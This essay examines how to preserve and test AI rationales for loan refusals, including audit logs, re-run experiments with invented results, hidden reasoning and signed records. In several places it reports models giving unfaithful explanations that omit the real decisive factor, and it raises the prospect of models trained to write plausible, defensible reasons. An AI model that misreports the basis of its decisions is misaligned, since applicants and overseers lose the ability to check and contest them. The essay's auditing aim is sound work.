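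Another argument for keeping rationales is that saved records reveal patterns. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system where an AI model drafts doctors' visit notes. The safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups and needs to know which version of the model was running and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few changes. The office couldn't learn either from a single note. One rationale that describes a 42 percent debt ratio as too high is unremarkable, but a thousand rationales might show that the model describes the same ratio as manageable for people in another neighborhood. This works only if the wording varies. If the model cites debt in every refusal, an examiner will learn more from the decisions and addresses than from the text.

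Records can also reduce the system owner's advantage. The lender can query its model whenever it likes, while Briggs depends on what the lender saved. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, note that records can help people affected by a system to challenge it. But the lender also controls the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. If a lender ran Briggs's file five times and saved only the answer that looked best, the log would be genuine but incomplete.

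The best evidence for keeping rationales comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on cases such as whether an employee would leave a company. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The paper reports how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation provided. For example, if the explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 76 percent, it provided 6 of the possible 30 points, or 20 percent. The actual figures ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those by other models, even stronger ones, which counts against having a separate model draft the reasons.

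But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A rationale is therefore a useful lead about how the model decides, but an examiner still has to check it.

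### Arguments against

The risk that people might give a rationale too much weight is a reason to control how a court uses it rather than to delete it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of AI in clinical decisions, warns that unfaithful explanations can lead to over-trust, and jurors could make the same mistake. But the lender has already sent Briggs its sentence about debt. Deleting the log would leave that sentence in evidence and remove the means of checking it.

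Chappidi and colleagues document problems with record-keeping in a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Sixteen percent said their organisation had to record information that it would prefer not to. Ten respondents cited privacy and consent as barriers to automatic recording, and 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One respondent described people making "mass changes to information" to meet targets, then reversing them after an audit.

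In the same survey, however, 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. The survey covered record-keeping in general, so it is only indirect evidence about rationales. A few sentences of text cost almost nothing to store, and most of the expense comes from connecting the systems that hold the other records. Ojewale and colleagues built open-source logging software to show that this is feasible with modest overhead.

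The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. The lender already holds Briggs's bank transactions, but a rationale could add a damaging inference, such as "spending suggests a gambling problem". The lender could reduce this risk by limiting who can read the rationale and deleting it once a dispute is no longer possible.

Keeping rationales could also encourage vendors to train models to write defensible text. Wang warns about a "judge-optimized" rationale generator, one that developers selected because its reasons sound plausible. Lenders who expect a court to read every rationale would have a motive to buy such a model. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, partly answers this concern, since developers can use tests of faithfulness as training targets. That helps only if vendors choose those targets, and a model could learn to pass one kind of test without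 becoming faithful in general. Deleting the rationales wouldn't remove this incentive, because lenders must still send applicants reasons.

### The contents of a testable record

A decision record can have every field filled in and still be useless. Brandes separates four properties of a record: whether it has the required structure, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Software can check only the structure. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, put one fault in each copy, and ran them through a standard format check. The check rejected the 51 copies that lacked a required section or field at the top level and accepted the other 113, including copies with blank answers.

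Real records can have the same weakness. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had submitted to an EU database after restricting users' content or accounts. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so another reader might count differently.

For a re-run test, the record needs at least eight items besides the rationale:

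| Item | What it lets an examiner check |
|---|---|
| Exact input | Which facts the model had, whether they were correct, and what to submit again |
| Prompt | Whether the instructions suggested a reason, limited its length or requested it after the answer |
| Model version | Whether the re-run uses the model that made the decision |
| Settings | How much the answers could vary, and how much reasoning the model could do |
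| Retrieved documents | Which policy or other material the software supplied, and whether it was current |
| Raw output | Whether the answer preceded the reasons, and what the lender left out of the letter |
| Human edits | Whether an employee changed the result or the reasons, and when |
| Notice sent | What the lender told the applicant, and whether it matched the output |

The exact input to the model may differ from the application form. If the lender's software cut Briggs's bank history to the last three months before submitting it, an expert who used the full year would be testing a different decision. Retrieved documents also matter, because if the model received an old policy without the exceptions to the 40 percent limit, it may have treated the limit as absolute.

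*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar record, with added fields for the thresholds that applied and whether a person overrode the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents also log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. These records have no settled format. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites two proposed logging formats that were still Internet-Drafts, working documents of an internet standards body, in November 2026.

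### Models that disappear

A lender that saves everything in the table can still lose access to the model. OpenAI's retirement list gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025. That is only 16 months later, but a US lender must keep a consumer's file for 25 months. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the models they were built on. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give only two weeks for preview models. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity.

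Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a later re-run remains possible in principle. But Anthropic acknowledges on its *Model deprecations* page that researchers lose access to retired models, and an applicant's expert would too. The lender could avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy. A lender that rents a model could at least run the test on disputed files during the notice period before the model is retired.

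### Answers that vary

Language models usually choose each word fragment partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero doesn't make a hosted model's output fully repeatable. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, lists several causes, including small rounding differences when the vendor's computers process many requests together, and variation in which parts of a model handle a request. The vendor may also update its systems without notice.

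An examiner can measure random variation by repeating the runs. An unannounced update is more serious because it may change the model under test. The examiner can partly check for one by re-running a sample of the lender's old files and comparing the refusal rate with the original rate. A large difference would suggest that the model or its setup has changed, but matching rates wouldn't prove that nothing had changed.

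### Reasoning text that vendors hide

The lender may never have received the model's full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation states that its interface doesn't return the raw reasoning text. Customers can request a summary or keep an encrypted version for later requests. Anthropic also returns at most a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) states that vendors do this partly to stop competitors copying their models. It also reports that hidden reasoning accounts for over 90 percent of the text in many leading models.

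Young found that models often mention a factor in their working text but not in their final answer, so Briggs's address might appear only in reasoning that the vendor can read. If the lender saved the encrypted copy of that reasoning and the vendor still had the key, a court might be able to get the vendor to decrypt it.

A summary of the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself, because a separate process decides what to leave out. Anthropic also warned in an earlier version of its documentation that its summarisation method could change, so two summaries from different months might differ even if the underlying reasoning was the same. The re-run test avoids this problem because it compares only the model's answers.

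### A worked test on one file

Suppose the lender kept Briggs's file and the model is still available. An expert runs three versions of the file through the model, 200 times each. The first is the original. In the second, she corrects the problem cited in the rationale by lowering his monthly debt payments from $1,932 to $1,800, which brings his debt ratio to 39 percent. In the third, she restores the original debts but replaces his address with a real one from across the river. The results below are invented.

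| Version | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate | Fall from original | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90% | – | – |
| Debt ratio corrected | 170 | 85% | 5 points | −1.5 to 11.5 points |
| Address replaced | 120 | 60% | 30 points | 22 to 38 points |

The interval allows for random variation in the answers. If the expert repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true difference. The usual formula for two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, with n runs of each version, is:

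(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the address, this is 0.30 ± 1.96 × √[(0.9 × 0.1)/200 + (0.6 × 0.4)/200], or 30 points plus or minus 8.

The model approves the original file one time in ten, so Briggs might have got the loan if the lender had run the model again.

Correcting the debt ratio lowers the refusal rate by 5 points, but the interval includes zero, so the ratio may have had no effect on its own or an effect of up to about 11 points. The test shows that correcting the ratio would have done little for Briggs, who would still be refused about 85 percent of the time, but it doesn't prove that the stated reason was false.

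The address clearly influenced the model, and its effect was larger than the debt ratio's. The two edited versions differ by 25 points, with an interval of about 17 to 33. This strongly supports a complaint that the lender's notice left out a principal reason. It doesn't prove that the model used the address as a stand-in for race. Proving that would require evidence about other neighbourhoods and applicants.

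The test also doesn't prove that Briggs would have got the loan with another address. Suppose the measured rates are exact and each of 100 runs uses the same random choices for both addresses. The model refuses the loan in 90 runs with the old address and 60 with the new one, so changing the address turns at least 30 of the 90 refusals into approvals. It can turn at most 40, because the model approves the loan in only 40 runs with the new address. The chance that this particular refusal depended on the address is therefore between 30/90 and 40/90, or 33 to 44 percent. If the law required Briggs to show that he would probably have succeeded but for his address, the test alone would not be enough.

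The expert should also run a version with both changes. Suppose the model refuses that version only 20 times in 200. With the new address, correcting the debt ratio then lowers the refusal rate from 60 percent to 10 percent. The debt ratio mattered a great deal, but the old address was usually enough to cause a refusal even with the debt ratio corrected. An expert who ran only the first three versions could have wrongly told the court that the debt ratio hardly mattered.

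### Why one re-run proves little

In the invented example, a single run with the new address ends in refusal 60 percent of the time, even though the address has a large effect. If the lender's own expert replaces the address, runs the file once and gets another refusal, the lender might present this as proof that the address was irrelevant, but it isn't. A single approval would help Briggs somewhat more, but the unchanged file is also approved in one run out of ten.

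Ten runs of each version wouldn't be enough either. Nine refusals with one version and six with the other would give an interval of roughly −6 to 66 points, and the formula is unreliable with so few runs. Smaller effects need more runs. At the rates in the table, the expert would need about 335 runs of each version before the interval for the debt ratio excluded zero.

Each run must start in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that a model's earlier answer can bias it if that answer is still in the text it is processing. The expert should also choose the edits before seeing any results, because testing many facts produces false positives.

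### How unrealistic edits mislead

Repeating the test doesn't correct for a badly edited file. If the expert had deleted Briggs's address, the model might have refused the application because it was incomplete, which would have hidden the effect of his neighbourhood. Replacing it can also mislead, because his bank transactions would still include shops near his real address. The model could then infer where he lived or treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud. Lowering his debt payments in one field but not in the transactions would create a similar contradiction.

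Mayne and colleagues found this problem in earlier research. When they applied one published editing method to breast cancer cases, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They also criticise tests that change only one thing at a time, because these miss factors that work in combination. They instead used real cases that differed in at most two features.

Briggs's expert could combine both approaches by editing the address and every transaction that reveals it, trying several real addresses on each side of the river, and comparing the results with real files such as the workmate's. Editing isolates the effect of the address but may produce files that look odd. Real files avoid that problem, though they differ in more ways than the address. If both tests suggest that the address affected the decision, the lender will find it harder to blame the edits.

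An organisation can also run simpler checks before it sends out any reasons. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that sorts money-laundering alerts and checks whether its explanations match its decisions. Adding those checks raised the system's score from 0.41 to 0.58 for naming changes that did reverse a decision, and from 0.57 to 0.76 for responding properly when cited evidence was missing. The improvement is worthwhile, but a lender with those scores would still send out many explanations that fail.

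### Signed chains of reasons

Kadaboina's proposal, Pramāṇa, would attach a signed record to each claim an AI system makes. For a claim about a measurement, the record links to the source data, and software checks that the two match. For a claim about a policy, it links to the quoted passage. For an inference, it lists the premises and the rule that connects them to the conclusion. The record also contains a digital fingerprint of each source, so that later changes can be detected.

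For Briggs, the chain might contain his income, his debts, the 40 percent limit and the conclusion "decline". The check would fail if his payslips showed $6,000 a month but the claim listed his income as $4,600, if the model had misquoted the policy, or if someone had changed the reason after Briggs complained.

The system would miss the failure that Briggs alleges. His debt ratio was 42 percent and the policy limit was 40, so every link in the chain could pass even if the decision depended on the address. Kadaboina says the system verifies the record of a decision, not the judgement behind it. It also can't stop someone from linking to a false source they created. If a language model has to judge whether the conclusion follows, a later check may give a different answer.

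A signed log proves that a rationale's text is unaltered, and a signature can also prove where the text came from. AWS's *Thinking encryption* page, for example, describes a signature that verifies that a block of reasoning came from Claude. Neither proves that the rationale faithfully describes how the model reached its decision, since a misleading rationale would carry an equally valid signature. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests a way of storing such records durably, notes that logging can support oversight but doesn't satisfy oversight duties by itself.

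### A standard for crediting explanations

Wang proposes four requirements for claiming that a language model has explained a human decision. Researchers must specify what the model is claimed to explain. Their evidence must rule out weaker possibilities, such as the model merely writing plausible reasons for a known outcome. The test must suit the claim, and the conclusion must not go beyond what they tested.

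All four also apply to a model's decisions. In Briggs's case, the claim would be that his debt ratio, not his address, caused this model to refuse his application. An expert could test the weaker possibility by telling the model that it had approved the application and asking why. If it wrote equally fluent reasons for approval, citing his steady job and manageable debts, the fluency of its reasons for refusal would be weak evidence that they were true. This wouldn't prove that the original reason was false, because a model can explain some decisions correctly and still invent reasons on request.

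Some of Wang's evidence, such as eye movements and reaction times, has no direct equivalent here. But when a model is used to explain a human decision, an account may be faithful to the model's calculations and still be wrong about the person. That problem doesn't arise in Briggs's case, because the model itself produced the refusal and an expert can experiment on it directly.

The standard catches exaggerated claims, such as a lender's argument that its model's explanations are reliable because the model predicts defaults well. But the standard doesn't produce evidence, and it can't reveal a factor that nobody thought to test.

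### Labels and independent access

An easier safeguard is to label the rationale with how it was written. Brandes's record format already has a section for how the record was produced. A label on Briggs's file could read, "Written by the deciding model after its answer; no reasoning text saved." Another lender might state on its label that a second model drafted the reasons from the application and the outcome alone. Such labels would stop a court from mistaking a drafting model's guess for the deciding model's reasoning, or a vendor's summary for the full text. They wouldn't show whether the reason was right, and a careless or dishonest lender could attach the wrong label.

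Without independent access to the model, only the lender can look for factors that the rationale omits. Brandes concludes that establishing whether a record is true requires something outside the record, and a re-run by Briggs's expert would provide it. The re-run would still miss any factors the expert didn't test, and it wouldn't show what the loan officer considered in those twelve seconds or whether refusing the loan was justified.

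The lender could also undermine the test by giving the expert a different model or a cleaned-up prompt. Signed logs help because the expert can compare the fingerprints of the prompt and the file with those recorded on the day of the refusal. The fingerprints can't confirm that a hosted model is unchanged, so the vendor would have to vouch for that.
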